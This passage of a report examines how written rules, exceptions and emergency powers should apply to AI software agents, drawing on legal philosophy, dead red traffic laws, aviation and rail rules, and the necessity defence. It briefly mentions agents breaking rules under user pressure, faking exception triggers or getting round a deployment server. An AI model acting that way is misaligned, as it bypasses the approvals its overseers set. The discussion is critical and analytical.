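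Developers of software agents can choose more freely. Few people would feel bad about penalising a program in training for an override that happened to work out. Developers can also have the deployment server reject any unapproved release, however confident the agent is, but this also blocks justified overrides.

### Equity and "unless"

Aristotle was more willing to allow departures from a law's wording. In the fifth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he observes that laws are general, but that no general statement is correct about some matters. He attributes this to the variety of human affairs and doesn't blame the law or its author. *Equity* corrects the law in such cases by supplying what the lawmaker would have said if present. Aristotle compares it to the flexible lead rule that builders on Lesbos bent to the shape of a stone.

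Applying equity to the case of the departed reviewer means considering what the company would have written if it had foreseen the departure. It would most likely have required another qualified engineer to approve the change, and is much less likely to have allowed an unreviewed release. Equity therefore supports finding a substitute reviewer more than overriding the rule. But this is still a guess, as GitLab's opposite defaults for ordinary approval rules and security policies show. An agent that had only the words "Never release until the reviewer approves" couldn't tell which default the rule's author would have wanted. Judges, who traditionally apply equity, also shouldn't have a stake in the result, whereas an agent trained to finish tasks has something like one.

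The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart thought that a rule could have exceptions nobody can list in full: "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." *The Exception Proves the Rule* (Holton, 2010) discusses his example of a promise to visit a friend that would mean neglecting someone dangerously ill. Breaking the promise is right, but that doesn't show that there was no rule about keeping promises.

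Holton objects that if the "unless" introduces a complete list, it contradicts the claim that no complete list is possible, while if it means "unless there is reason not to", the rule is trivial. Holton's solution, developed for moral rules, lets the clause refer to other rules without naming them. "Killing is wrong" applies unless another rule covers the same facts plus an additional one and gives the opposite verdict, as a rule permitting killing in self-defence does. Any complete argument from the first rule then needs an extra premise, which Holton calls "That's it", stating that no such further rule and facts exist.

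This gives an agent something definite to look for. If the company's handbook allows the head of engineering to approve changes after a reviewer leaves, that provision displaces the original rule once the head has approved. If the company has no such provision, and no more general principle applies, the original rule stands. The argument doesn't depend on whether the agent would prefer to release. The "That's it" premise is the weak point, because an agent that finds nothing in the handbook may have missed a page or read an old edition.

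Endicott (2001), in *Are there any Rules?*, contrasts a red light with a chess bishop. A driver who runs the light while fleeing assassins, or while rushing a dying passenger to hospital, could hope that an English magistrate would find no breach, even if no lawmaker had written an exemption. But a player who moves a bishop sideways has not made a chess move, however desperate the position. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, argues that Hart was wrong to think legal rules must always be open to unlisted exceptions. If Schauer is right, a company can choose which of its standing rules allow such exceptions, and it would help to tell the agent which ones do.

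### When the duty cannot be met

"Ought implies can" means that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Heuer's account of reasons includes a version of this principle, since it holds that agents have reasons only for actions open to them. Once the reviewer has left, the agent therefore no longer has any duty to obtain that reviewer's approval, but it still has a duty not to release without it, because it can still meet that duty.

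The principle matters more when the company has also ordered a release by Friday. The agent then ought to refrain from an unapproved release, written $O(A)$, and ought to release by Friday, written $O(B)$. Standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, combines these into $O(A \wedge B)$, a duty to do both. Doing both is impossible, so if ought implies can, we must reject either one of the duties or the step that combined them. The logic doesn't determine which. An agent that drops the approval rule and keeps the deadline is making its own choice, because the impossibility of doing both doesn't require that one.

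(The excuse is weaker still if the agent caused the impossibility, for instance by closing the reviewer's account itself.)

An agent that can't meet a duty usually acquires others. Philosophers call these *contrary-to-duty obligations*. Someone who can't get to the promised lunch should phone the friend. An agent that misses Friday's deadline should tell the customer and the company. They seem obvious, but they are surprisingly hard to write in logic, as the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963. Let $d$ mean that the agent meets the deadline and $n$ that it sends a notice of delay, and adapt Chisholm's puzzle as follows:

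- $O(d)$: it ought to meet the deadline.
- $O(d \rightarrow \neg n)$: it ought to be that, if it meets the deadline, it sends no notice.
- $\neg d \rightarrow O(n)$: if it misses the deadline, it ought to send a notice.
- $\neg d$: it misses the deadline.

The first two lines imply $O(\neg n)$, that the agent ought not to send the notice, and the last two imply $O(n)$, that it ought to. Yet the four instructions are sensible together.

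A common repair is to rank the possible outcomes and read a conditional duty as a statement about the best ones that remain. Meeting the deadline without a notice comes first, missing it with a notice second, and missing it without one third. Once the deadline has passed, the first outcome is gone, but the second is still better than the third. In the same way, an agent that can't get its reviewer's approval still has better and worse options, and releasing the code just to finish the task may be among the worst.

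Contrary-to-duty instructions, which say what to do if a rule is broken, can be misread as permission to break it. Logicians use the example "if you are going to murder someone, you ought to do it gently," which doesn't permit gentle murder. Similarly, a developer hoping to limit the damage from a breach might write, "If you release without approval, release to 1% of users first." An agent looking for a way forward could easily read this as a procedure for releasing without approval, so the developer should add that approval is still required.

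### What an exception costs to write

Many of these difficulties would go away if the company had written down what to do when a reviewer leaves. But writing exceptions takes time and money, and Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) analyses when it is worthwhile. Kaplow uses "rule" in a narrower sense than the rest of this report does. A *rule*, such as "drive no faster than 55 miles per hour", gets its content before people act, while a *standard*, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", gets its content afterwards, when someone judges what they did.

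Under either a rule or a standard, somebody has to work out the right speed. With a rule, the lawmaker does this once. With a standard, drivers do it each time they try to predict what a court would accept, and courts do it each time they decide a case. A rule therefore takes less work overall when cases are frequent and alike. A standard takes less when they are rare and varied, since most of the detail written for rare cases would never be used.

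Suppose an exception for departed reviewers costs $10,000 to write, including the work of building it into the release system and testing it. Without it, a manager has to sort out each blocked release, which costs $20 more than letting the exception handle it. The exception pays for itself after

$$\frac{10{,}000}{20}=500\ \text{uses}.$$

A small company that loses a reviewer once a month would take almost 42 years to see 500 cases, while a platform with 500 such customers would see that many in a month. This is a reason for platforms to write common exceptions and for individual companies to leave the rare ones to a manager.

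The calculation assumes that the cases are alike. If they vary so that the exception gives a wrong result in 1% more cases than the manager would, and each wrong result costs $1,000, the average saving falls by $10 and the break-even point doubles to 1,000 uses. At 2%, the saving disappears and the exception never recovers its cost.

Kaplow separates when someone supplies the detail from how much detail there is, and *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) makes the same distinction. A rule can have as much detail as its author is willing to work out, and a judge can apply a standard crudely, so rules are not necessarily cruder than standards, though people often complain that rules are crude. An agent that approves every change it considers "low risk" is applying a standard with very little detail.

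Writing down who decides can be much cheaper than writing down what they should decide. Schauer distinguishes rules that give someone the power to decide from rules that determine the outcome. "If the reviewer's account is closed, ask the head of engineering" is the first kind. It might take $50 of somebody's time to write, and if each use saves $5 of time spent looking for the right person, the rule pays for itself after ten uses. Someone must still spend time judging each release, but that person has the authority to do so.

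Written exceptions also affect how people read the cases left out. Holton traces the saying "the exception proves the rule" to Cicero's defence of Balbus, a man from Gades (now Cádiz) whose right to Roman citizenship had been challenged. Rome's treaties with some peoples barred them from citizenship, and Cicero argued that where a treaty had no such clause, citizenship must be allowed. By the same reasoning, a company that lets a deputy approve when the reviewer is on holiday has implied that the ordinary rule holds for every other absence. This inference isn't always safe, because people sometimes write exceptions that aren't needed or overlook ones that are. In 1792 the English judge Lord Kenyon suspected that anxious legislators had added a clause to a statute merely to exclude cases the statute would never have covered. Similarly, whoever wrote the holiday clause may never have thought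 about resignations.

### Faked triggers

Once an exception is written down, anyone who wants its result has a reason to cause or fake its trigger. If approval passes to the team lead when an account is closed, a team lead with administrator rights can close the account. If two days of silence are enough to proceed, an engineer can submit risky changes just before a holiday. An agent could do either itself. If each honest use saves $20, one successful fake that costs the company $100,000 cancels the savings from 5,000 honest uses.

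Lawyers know this problem from *Riggs v. Palmer*, which Endicott and Schauer both discuss. Elmer Palmer's grandfather had left him a farm in his will, and Palmer poisoned him for fear that he would change it. The will was valid, but in 1889 the New York Court of Appeals refused to give Palmer the farm. A court applying only the written requirements for wills would have rewarded the murder. According to Schauer, a significant number of courts did let killers inherit, even though they knew the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong.

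Riggs may be a reason to prefer discretion to written exceptions, because the judges caught an abuse that the law of wills hadn't provided for. But people can exploit discretion too. The travel-planning agent described earlier broke its no-flights rule because a user was in a hurry. Under a flexible standard, anyone who wants an exception may only need to overstate how urgent the task is or how hard the rule is to meet. Many agents also run on copies of the same model, so a story that persuades one will probably persuade others, and an attacker can try different versions until one works.

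A written trigger at least gives the company something specific to protect. The company can require the agent to check the account's status in the staff directory instead of accepting a message about it. It can also apply the lesson of Riggs by writing the exception so that a closed account transfers approval only if the person who closed it has no stake in the release.

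## Traffic, rail and aviation rules that state their own exceptions

Legislators have been writing override conditions into traffic law for years. In many American states, a motorcyclist may ride through a red light that has failed to detect the motorcycle. Riders call the laws that allow this "dead red" laws, and Burgess (2021), in *American Motorcyclist*, counted 15 states with one. Comparing them is useful because legislatures have written the same exception in quite different ways.

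### Why a sensor can miss a motorcycle

Some traffic lights stay green for the main road until a sensor detects a vehicle on the side road. The usual sensor is an inductive loop, a coil of wire under the road surface that carries an alternating current. When a car stops over the coil, the current sets up smaller currents in the car's metal, and these change the coil's electrical behaviour. If the change is large enough, the controller registers a vehicle. A motorcycle contains far less metal than a car, so the change may be too small for the controller to register it.

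Burgess describes riders who jump up and down on the seat to trigger the loop, which doesn't work because the loop doesn't detect weight. Engineers can make a loop more sensitive, but one that is too sensitive will respond to cars in the next lane.

The rule "wait for green" can now hold the rider at the light indefinitely. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's bill *Relating to the traffic code*, riders have to either disregard the signal or wait for another vehicle to trigger it. Burgess mentions another option, making a few right turns to get around the junction, and quotes an American Motorcyclist Association official who once put the kickstand down and ran over to press the pedestrian button.

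None of the dead red laws below requires a rider to try the button first, which is reasonable because the rider would have to leave a motorcycle standing in the road. A software agent can usually try the equivalent, such as asking a deputy, with almost no effort, so a company writing an exception for agents could easily require it.

### Who may go, and after how long

The table compares five states' laws with a Utah bill for car drivers. A *cycle* is one complete run through the light's sequence of greens.

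| State | Who may go | Minimum wait | What must be wrong with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Motorcycles and bicycles | A reasonable time, at least 120 seconds | It has malfunctioned, or has missed the vehicle because of its size or weight |
| Washington | Motorcycles, mopeds and bicycles | One cycle | Its sensor doesn't work for a vehicle of that size or composition |
| Virginia | Motorcycles, mopeds and bicycles | Two cycles or two minutes, whichever is shorter | Nothing specified |
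| Tennessee | Motorcycles and bicycles | None | Its sensor doesn't work for a vehicle of that size |
| Pennsylvania | Any vehicle | None stated | Its sensor has failed to detect the vehicle |
| Utah (bill) | Cars | 90 seconds | The driver has reasonably concluded that it is malfunctioning |

Most of these states limit the exception to the vehicles that sensors tend to miss. This also makes the exception harder to abuse, because a police officer can easily see whether someone is riding a motorcycle. Pennsylvania gives the exception to everyone. ABA Journal's *Red light malfunctioning?* reports that the sponsor of Utah's bill for cars had to rewrite it because critics feared that drivers would run red lights whenever the road was empty. The Hawaii bill would apply only between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., when there is less traffic to hit and a rider might wait a long time for a car to come along. Utah's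 version for cyclists applies only to people aged 16 or over, according to a table by the League of American Bicyclists (2020).

A wait set in seconds is easy to apply, but it isn't adjusted to how the light normally behaves. Suppose a light has a 150-second cycle and shows red to a side road for 130 seconds of it. A Virginia rider who arrives just as it turns red may go after 120 seconds, which is ten seconds before it turns green. A Washington rider has to wait a full cycle, so the light will turn green first. At a light with a 45-second cycle, the wait is 45 seconds in Washington and 90 in Virginia, but still at least 120 in Illinois.

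Counting cycles doesn't work if the light never changes. This can happen when a light stays green for the main road until its sensor detects a waiting vehicle, and the sensor misses the only one there. A Washington rider could then wait forever for the exception to begin. Virginia avoids this by adding a two-minute limit, which runs out whatever the light does. An AI agent's exception can fail in the same way if it begins "after the next weekly review meeting" and the company cancels its weekly meetings.

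Two minutes of red is by itself fairly weak evidence that a light is broken (the chance is only 7% under the assumptions used earlier). But a motorcyclist has more reason than a car driver to suspect the sensor from the start, and the precautions discussed below make a wrong guess less dangerous.

Pennsylvania's law sets no waiting time. PennDOT, the state's transport department, and the state police advise drivers to use common sense. The light must be obviously malfunctioning, for example by going through several cycles without giving the driver a green. In Kaplow's terms, this is a standard rather than a rule.

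### What has to be wrong with the light

Under FindLaw's text of *Washington Revised Code Title 46. Motor Vehicles § 46.61.184*, the light must use a detection device, and the device must be inoperative because of the vehicle's "size or composition". A rider waiting at the line may be unable to check either condition.

Virginia's state code, as published by the Virginia Legislative Information System, by contrast requires the rider to stop for the required time, take due care, treat the light as a stop sign, decide that it is safe to go, and yield to other traffic. The light doesn't have to be faulty. Riders can therefore check every condition for themselves, but some will lawfully pass a light that was working.

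The choice matters for agents too. An agent with no access to staff records can't be sure whether "Proceed if the reviewer has left" applies. It can measure the condition in "Proceed if the reviewer has not answered for five working days", but that version also covers reviewers who are merely busy. The second version works like the leases described earlier.

Illinois law requires an actual fault, such as a signal failing to detect a motorcycle because of the vehicle's "size or weight", although detector loops don't respond to weight. This error probably makes no practical difference, because the law also covers any other malfunction. Naming the wrong cause could matter in a narrower exception. If a company allowed an override only when "the reviewer's account has expired", an agent that found the account deleted wouldn't know whether the exception applied.

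### Stopping and yielding

The rider must take all the precautions because the oncoming driver has a green light and no reason to expect a motorcycle. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0577*, passed in 2026, requires the rider to stop, wait, yield to oncoming traffic that has a green light, and then follow the rules for a stop sign.

Dead red laws separate the two questions from the earlier red-light example. The rider must wait long enough to tell whether the light is dead, and must then yield, which means checking whether the junction is clear, so a rider who is wrong about the light has still looked for traffic.

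The laws also give the rider a replacement rule, which is to treat the red light as a stop sign. Every driver already knows how to do that. In the closed-reviewer case, a comparable exception might be "If the reviewer has left, treat the change as one that any senior engineer may approve." This would still require a review, whereas "If the reviewer has left, the approval rule does not apply" would not.

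### Who bears the risk of a mistake

Suppose a rider in Washington waits through a full cycle, decides that the sensor has missed the motorcycle, and goes. If the light was on a timer and had no sensor, the rider has broken the law, because a mistaken belief about the device is no defence. Tennessee has the same provision, according to FindLaw's January 2024 copy of its code. Riders in both states may act on their own judgment, but they are liable if they are wrong.

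Schauer's version of this approach relied on very severe penalties, but a traffic fine is small and deters people only modestly. If a rider is 90% sure that the sensor has failed and would be fined $150 if wrong, going costs $15 on average, and many people would pay that to get home.

Utah's bill for cars gives drivers a defence for running a red light if they wait 90 seconds and reasonably conclude that the light is malfunctioning, apparently even if they are wrong. But this is an *affirmative defence*, so running the light is still an offence. An officer can write a ticket, and the driver then has to show in court that the conditions were met. The 90-second wait could be hard to prove without a dashboard camera.

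Software agents keep logs, so an affirmative defence would suit them better than it suits drivers. A company could flag every override as a violation and clear it only if the log shows that the agent waited, checked the account and found it closed. The evidence for this would have to come from the systems involved, not from the agent's own summary.

Fault in a crash is a separate question from a ticket. The Tennessee Highway Safety Office's *Laws in Tennessee* (2020), a card for motorcyclists, says that if a crash occurs, the motorcycle that went through the light "is presumed at fault". In RVANews' *Law lets bikes run red lights (kind of)*, the sponsor of Virginia's law similarly said that a rider who pulled out and caused an accident would have the same liability as at a stop sign.

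Illinois law is less clear. A collision after a driver passes a stop sign counts as initial evidence that the driver failed to yield. But the dead red exception refers riders to a different section of the code, which mainly covers where to stop, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the presumption applies to them. Drafters can save work by borrowing an existing rule, but only if they cite the right section.

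### Rewriting the exception

Illinois has changed its wording repeatedly. The Illinois General Assembly's original bill, *An Act concerning transportation*, let riders go after a "reasonable period of time". A follow-up bill, *SB2528* (2011), proposed a minimum wait of 120 seconds, which is now in the law. Both bills excluded cities of two million people or more, which in Illinois means only Chicago, so riders there had no exception for over a decade.

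The legislature removed that exclusion in 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0260* struck out the words about large cities, along with the words "after stopping", which came directly after them. The second deletion looks like an accident. The change took effect on 15 August 2025 (Illinois General Assembly, *HB2983*, 2025), and the 2026 act put the stopping requirement back. The deletion probably harmed no one, since a rider who has waited 120 seconds at a red light has normally stopped. But a legislature with professional drafters deleted a safety condition while widening an exception, and a company that keeps its agents' rules in a shared text file could easily do the same.

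The original bill also barred counties and smaller cities from using red-light cameras to ticket motorcyclists whose light had failed to change. Without such a provision, a rider could follow the exception and still get a fine. Similarly, a company that allows a release after a reviewer leaves also has to change the deployment server that rejects unapproved releases. Otherwise the server will block a release the agent has permission to make, and the agent may look for a way around the server.

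Some officials have opposed these laws. Georgia's legislature passed a dead red bill, but the governor vetoed it. Police and prosecutors opposed Utah's bill for cars, but the committee approved it.

The evidence on crashes is poor. ABA Journal reports that the Utah sponsor said the state's motorcycle law had caused no problems in several years. The sponsor of a separate bill for cyclists said accidents hadn't increased in Idaho in the 32 years since that state passed a similar law. Both were trying to pass bills. The cyclists' bill also covered working lights, so Idaho's experience is only indirect evidence about broken ones. A small effect would also be hard to find in a state's accident totals. If a state has 3,000 motorcycle crashes a year, chance alone will typically move the total by about 55 in either direction, easily enough to hide ten extra crashes at dead red lights.

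### Dark signals

An unlit traffic signal is a much easier case, because drivers can see the failure on arrival and don't have to infer it from a long delay. In Illinois, according to FindLaw's *Illinois Statutes Chapter 625. Vehicles § 5/11-305*, they must stop as if at a stop sign. The rule applies to every driver and has no waiting period.

A signal failure is usually visible to everyone at the junction. In a power cut, all four approaches go dark together and the junction becomes an all-way stop. When a red light fails to change for a rider, only the rider has reason to think something is wrong, so the rider must yield to everyone, while drivers at a dark junction can take turns.

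The Illinois rule depends on the lamps "facing such vehicle", so it also covers a signal that is dark on only one side. Cross traffic may then still have a green light, so a driver who assumes that everyone else will stop could be badly wrong.

Some signals are also dark by design. A *pedestrian hybrid beacon* at a crossing normally stays dark until somebody presses the button. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0158* defined these beacons in the state's vehicle code, and the rule that drivers must stop at a dark signal now exempts them. Without the exemption, drivers would have to stop at a beacon that was working normally. An agent could make the same mistake by treating an empty response from an approval service as an outage, if the service returns nothing when no approval is needed.

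Under Tennessee's rule, if vehicles arrive from different directions at about the same time, the driver on the left yields to the one on the right. This works for two cars, but if four arrive together, one from each direction, every driver has somebody on the right to wait for. This is the circular wait in Coffman and colleagues' four-car example. People resolve it by waving someone through. Software agents following the same rule exactly would need another way to break the tie.

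Tennessee also excludes flashing signals from its definition of an inoperative signal, because drivers must still obey a flashing light. The Washington State Legislature's index to its traffic code lists "Nonfunctioning signal lights" and inoperative detection devices as separate sections.

In the case of the reviewer whose account was closed, the lesson is mostly for whoever builds the approval system. If the system still shows "awaiting review" after the account closes, the agent is like a driver stuck at a red light that never changes. If it shows "reviewer unavailable, send to the head of engineering", the agent doesn't have to infer anything, and everyone else involved can see the same message.

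### When a pilot's instructions stop

A pilot whose radio fails in cloud cannot stop to decide what to do, as a driver at a junction can, or ask air traffic control for instructions. The US rule for this case, 14 CFR 91.185, sets out in advance what the pilot should do.

If the pilot can see well enough to fly without air traffic control's guidance, the rule is to stay in those conditions and land as soon as practicable. Otherwise, the pilot works through a list to find the route:

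1. Fly the route in the last clearance received.
2. If the controller was steering the aircraft by radar towards a particular point or route, fly directly to it.
3. With no assigned route, fly the one the controller said to expect.
4. Failing that, fly the route in the flight plan.

The pilot flies at the highest of three altitudes: the last one assigned, the minimum safe altitude for instrument flight on that stretch of the route, and any altitude the controller said to expect. Suppose the last assigned altitude was 7,000 feet, the controller didn't mention another to expect, and the minimum is 9,000 feet over some mountains and 5,000 before and after them. The pilot flies at 7,000, climbs to 9,000 for the mountains, and returns to 7,000.

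The rule is meant to make the pilot predictable. The controller can't speak to the pilot but knows the same rule and flight plan, and so can move other aircraft out of the way. A pilot who improvised a better route would be harder to protect. The pilot can also set the transponder to code 7600 to signal to controllers that the radio has failed.

The rule also covers pilots who have been told to wait. A controller who tells a pilot to circle at a given point normally gives a time to expect further clearance. If the radio fails, the pilot waits until that time, then leaves the holding point or, if the approach starts there, begins the approach. As with a lease, the pilot can proceed without an answer because both sides knew the time in advance. A company could do the same by having its agents state in every approval request what they will do, and when, if nobody answers.

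Another rule, 14 CFR 91.3, is much more general than this detailed one. It gives the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft and, in an emergency that requires immediate action, allows the pilot to break any of the operating rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The pilot must then send a written report if the Federal Aviation Administration asks for one. The agency's manual for pilots says that no set of procedures could cover every radio failure, and refers pilots to this emergency power if the situation requires it.

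The lost-communication rule covers a failure that the agency could foresee, and it leaves little to the pilot's judgment. The emergency power covers other emergencies, but it relies on a trained pilot who is on board and will probably die if the decision is bad. An AI agent has no such stake in the outcome, so giving it a written fallback is much easier to justify than giving it the pilot's general power.

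### Passing red signals on an Indian railway

Indian Railways uses automatic signals on busy lines. The track is divided into short sections, and the signal at the start of each one turns red while a train is in it. A fault can also turn the signal red, and the driver usually can't tell from the cab whether the cause is a train or a fault.

The stop-and-proceed rule lets a train pass a red automatic signal. The driver first stops and waits for one minute by day or two by night. If the signal is still red, the driver goes on with great caution, slowly enough to stop short of any obstruction. The wait doesn't establish that the signal is faulty, so the driver has to act as though there were a train ahead. Under a dead red law, by contrast, the rider looks both ways and then crosses at normal speed.

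Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a train travelling at 75 km/h needs 25 times the distance to stop as one at 15 km/h if the brakes act with the same force.

On 17 June 2024, a goods train ran into the back of the Kanchanjunga Express near Rangapani in West Bengal, killing ten people, including the goods train's driver. The automatic signals on that stretch had been faulty since early morning, and station staff had been giving each driver a form, T/A 912, that authorised them to pass the red signals. Railway officials at first blamed the goods train's driver for ignoring a signal.

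The official inquiry, by the Commissioner of Railway Safety, found failures well beyond those of the train's crew. The authority was improper and didn't state a speed limit. Seven trains, including the two that collided, entered the section with the same kind of form that morning, and their drivers interpreted it differently. Only the driver of the Kanchanjunga Express kept to 15 km/h and stopped for a minute at each faulty signal. The inquiry called the collision an accident in waiting and criticised the training that drivers and station staff had received.

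Six of the seven drivers made the same mistake, so it is hard to blame one careless person. A form that lists the signals a driver may pass is easy to read as meaning that the line is clear. The form lifted the rule the drivers knew, "stop at red", without restating the conditions that made it safe to lift. The driver who followed those conditions had their train hit, because going slowly is only safe if the driver behind goes slowly too.

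Written permissions for agents can fail in the same way. Suppose a manager writes, "The approval service is down, so you may release without it today," but means only small changes, released to a few users at a time. An agent might read this as permission to release everything. If several agents receive the message, some will probably read it more broadly than others, and the careful ones may build on releases that the others should have held back. The manager should state the limits in the message. Letting only one change through at a time would be safer still, as a railway can do by keeping a second train out of a section of track until the first has left it.

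### A driverless car that has to ask

Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act, added in 2021, sets technical requirements for cars that drive themselves with nobody on board in control. Such a car must obey traffic law and may not decide for itself to override it. If it could continue only by breaking that law, it must put itself into a *minimal-risk condition*, which means stopping in the safest place it can reach and switching on its hazard lights.

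The car must then propose manoeuvres that would let it continue, and send data about the situation to its *technical supervision*, a person who monitors it remotely and decides whether to approve one of them. In the earlier example of a car stuck behind a stalled vehicle on a road with a solid centre line, the car would stop, propose crossing the line, and send the supervisor its sensor data. It could not cross without the supervisor's approval, even if the road looked clear.

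The car works out possible routes, which it does well, and a supervisor who isn't trying to finish the journey makes the decision. Giving the supervisor specific options is also more useful than just stopping and reporting that the car is stuck. An agent held up by a closed account could similarly name two engineers who are qualified to review the change and ask its principal to choose.

The car must refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor specifies it, and stay in, or return to, the minimal-risk condition. This lets the car be more cautious than the supervisor but never less, which is sensible when the supervisor is looking at a screen and may not have seen a cyclist coming up behind.

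The scheme depends on the supervisor being reachable. If the radio link fails, the car must again put itself into the minimal-risk condition, and it has no equivalent of the pilot's list of routes to follow after losing contact. The German legislature could make stopping the fallback because a car can stop and an aircraft in flight can't. But a stopped car may block a narrow street with an ambulance behind it, and it will stay there until the link returns or someone arrives to move it.

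## Necessity and emergency authority in the courts

An ambulance driver stuck behind a stopped driverless car might mount the pavement to get past. If no traffic rule allows this, the driver can ask a court afterwards to excuse it under the *necessity defence*, which argues that breaking a rule avoided a greater harm. Judges have usually been reluctant to accept this defence.

The answer in the closed-reviewer case depends on what is waiting for approval. It might be a routine release, such as a tidier settings page that the company has promised a customer, or an urgent security fix. In the urgent version, the agent discovers at 2 a.m. on a Saturday that a flaw lets outsiders download customers' records, and the server's logs show that somebody is doing so. The agent has written a fix, but the only reviewer who can approve it has left.

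### What a defendant has to show

The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a template for state criminal law. Section 3.02, which the encyclopedia article *Justification* quotes, gives a defence to someone who breaks a law believing it necessary to avoid a harm, provided that harm is greater than the one the law was meant to prevent. The defence is unavailable if the law already has an exception or defence for the situation, or if the legislature plainly meant to exclude this one.

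People who caused the danger themselves don't always lose the defence. Suppose a camper carelessly starts a fire and then cuts down a neighbour's trees to stop it spreading. Under the Code, the camper can still plead necessity to an offence that requires intent, but not to one that requires only carelessness.

The Code doesn't require the harm to be imminent. Hawaii's version, *Choice of evils* in the Hawaii Revised Statutes, is almost identical but adds the word "imminent". Hoffheimer reports in *Codifying Necessity* that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any general necessity defence, though judges in some of those places recognise one anyway.

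Canadian judges developed their own test for the necessity defence. The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Perka, Nelson, Hines and Johnson* (1984) concerned a ship carrying marijuana from Colombia to Alaska. The ship had mechanical trouble in bad weather and ran aground on the Canadian coast, where the captain had the cargo unloaded because he feared the ship would capsize. Police seized over 33 tons of marijuana, and prosecutors charged the crew with importing it. A jury acquitted them, but the Supreme Court upheld an order for a new trial because the trial judge hadn't told the jury to consider whether the crew had a lawful way out. Being smugglers didn't rule out the defence. Their own fault would have done so only if they should have foreseen an emergency that would make them break the law.

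The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Latimer* (2001) lists three requirements for the defence of necessity: imminent peril, no reasonable legal alternative, and proportion between the harm done and the harm avoided. Robert Latimer had killed his severely disabled daughter, who was in constant pain and faced another operation. The court held that he couldn't put the defence to the jury. Her life wasn't in immediate danger, he could have accepted more treatment for her pain, and killing her was far out of proportion to the suffering it ended.

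Strictly requiring that harm be imminent can make people wait until it is too late to help. *Re A (Conjoined Twins)* (2001), an English judgment that reviews the law of necessity at length, quotes a judge's jury instructions from a 1930s abortion trial. The judge said that a doctor who expected the patient to die in childbirth didn't have to wait until she was in immediate danger. Presumably the law requires imminence because a lawful solution may become available in the meantime, so the requirement has little point when none will.

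In Perka, most of the judges treated necessity as an excuse for people under more pressure than anyone could withstand. That reasoning is of little use for software agents. The travel-planning agent described earlier broke its no-flights rule under pressure, but its developer should regard that as a fault to fix. The Model Penal Code is more useful here because it treats a necessary act as the right choice.

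The table applies the requirements of both systems to the two releases.

| Requirement | Routine release | Urgent security fix |
|---|---|---|
| Grave and imminent harm | Not met: a customer is annoyed | Met: somebody is copying records now |
| No reasonable lawful alternative | Not met: the agent can ask for a new reviewer and wait | Not met if the agent is allowed to switch off the affected page |
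| Proportion | Not met: a bug could do more harm than the delay | Probably met if the fix is small and easy to undo |
| No fault in creating the danger | Met, unless the agent closed the account | In doubt if the agent's own earlier change opened the hole |
| No contrary choice by the rule-maker | Not met if the company has chosen to block releases when a reviewer leaves | Not met if the company has an emergency procedure and the agent ignores it |

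The security fix is most likely to fail on the second requirement. The U.S. Supreme Court majority in *United States v. Bailey* (1980) said that, under any definition of necessity, the defence fails if there was a reasonable, legal alternative. Suppose the theft costs the company $20,000 an hour, and the head of engineering will wake up in eight hours. Doing nothing until then would cost $160,000. Releasing the fix without review has a 5% chance of causing a $500,000 outage, for an expected cost of $25,000. Switching off the page would stop the theft but lose $5,000 an hour in sales, or $40,000 over the eight hours.

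On cost alone, the agent should release the fix. Under the necessity defence it should probably switch off the page, because that breaks no rule and $40,000 isn't an unreasonable price for stopping a theft. Switching off the page costs the company $15,000 more than releasing the fix, but the company doesn't have to rely on the agent's opinion of its own code. Even the $15,000 figure depends on the agent's estimate of the risk of an outage, and if the true chance is 8%, the two options cost the same.

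### Who decides that it was necessary

In July 1884, Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens were adrift in an open boat after losing their yacht in a storm. They killed Richard Parker, the ship's boy, and ate him. The jury found that the men would probably have died otherwise, and that Parker, who was weaker, would probably have died before them. In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, the England and Wales High Court still held that the killing was murder. The Crown later commuted the death sentences.

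Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice, asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" The men who decided that the killing was necessary stood to benefit from it, and they chose the person least able to resist. They also had to guess whether and when a ship would come. If one had rescued them the next day, or if none had ever come, the killing would have achieved nothing.

An agent trained to finish tasks has a similar but much milder conflict of interest, so its statement that the settings page must go out tonight should count for very little. The security fix is easier to defend, because the server's logs show the theft whatever the agent thinks. But the logs don't show that the fix is safe, which is what a reviewer would have judged.

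English judges have since accepted a related defence, *duress of circumstances*, for people who reasonably fear death or serious injury. It covers nearly every crime but still excludes murder. A company could likewise list a few actions that no emergency justifies, such as deleting the only backup of its customers' data.

The killing at issue in Re A resembled the one for which Dudley and Stephens were convicted. Surgeons wanted to separate conjoined twins, known in court as Jodie and Mary. The operation would kill Mary, but without it both girls would probably die within months. The Court of Appeal allowed the operation. Mary could not have survived separately, so the surgeons weren't choosing a victim as Dudley and Stephens had. The doctors also had time to get a ruling first, so judges with no stake in the operation made the decision.

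Re A also draws on Justice Wilson's separate opinion in Perka. Wilson argued that only a conflict between two legal duties can justify breaking the law, not a conflict between a legal duty and somebody's view of the public good. If the company has told its agent to protect customers' records, the security fix involves a conflict between two instructions from the same principal. An agent that merely thinks customers would like the new settings page has no such conflict.

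### Returning to the rule

The defendants in Bailey escaped from a Washington jail in August 1976 and blamed threats and bad conditions inside. The U.S. Supreme Court didn't decide whether those reasons justified leaving. Escape is a continuing offence, so even a prisoner who flees a burning jail must surrender once safe. The defendants needed evidence of a genuine effort to surrender as soon as the pressure ended, but they had remained free for between one and three and a half months.

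The trial jury had heard five days of evidence about conditions in the jail. But the defence also required some evidence of an attempt to surrender, and vague statements about good intentions didn't count.

Running unreviewed code is also a continuing breach. Once the agent releases the security fix, the theft stops and the emergency ends. The agent should then immediately send the fix to someone who can review it, and hold the next change for approval as usual. Logging a plan to seek review later is not enough, much as the prisoners' good intentions were not. The agent also can't release the new settings page along with the fix.

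### Fire engines at red lights

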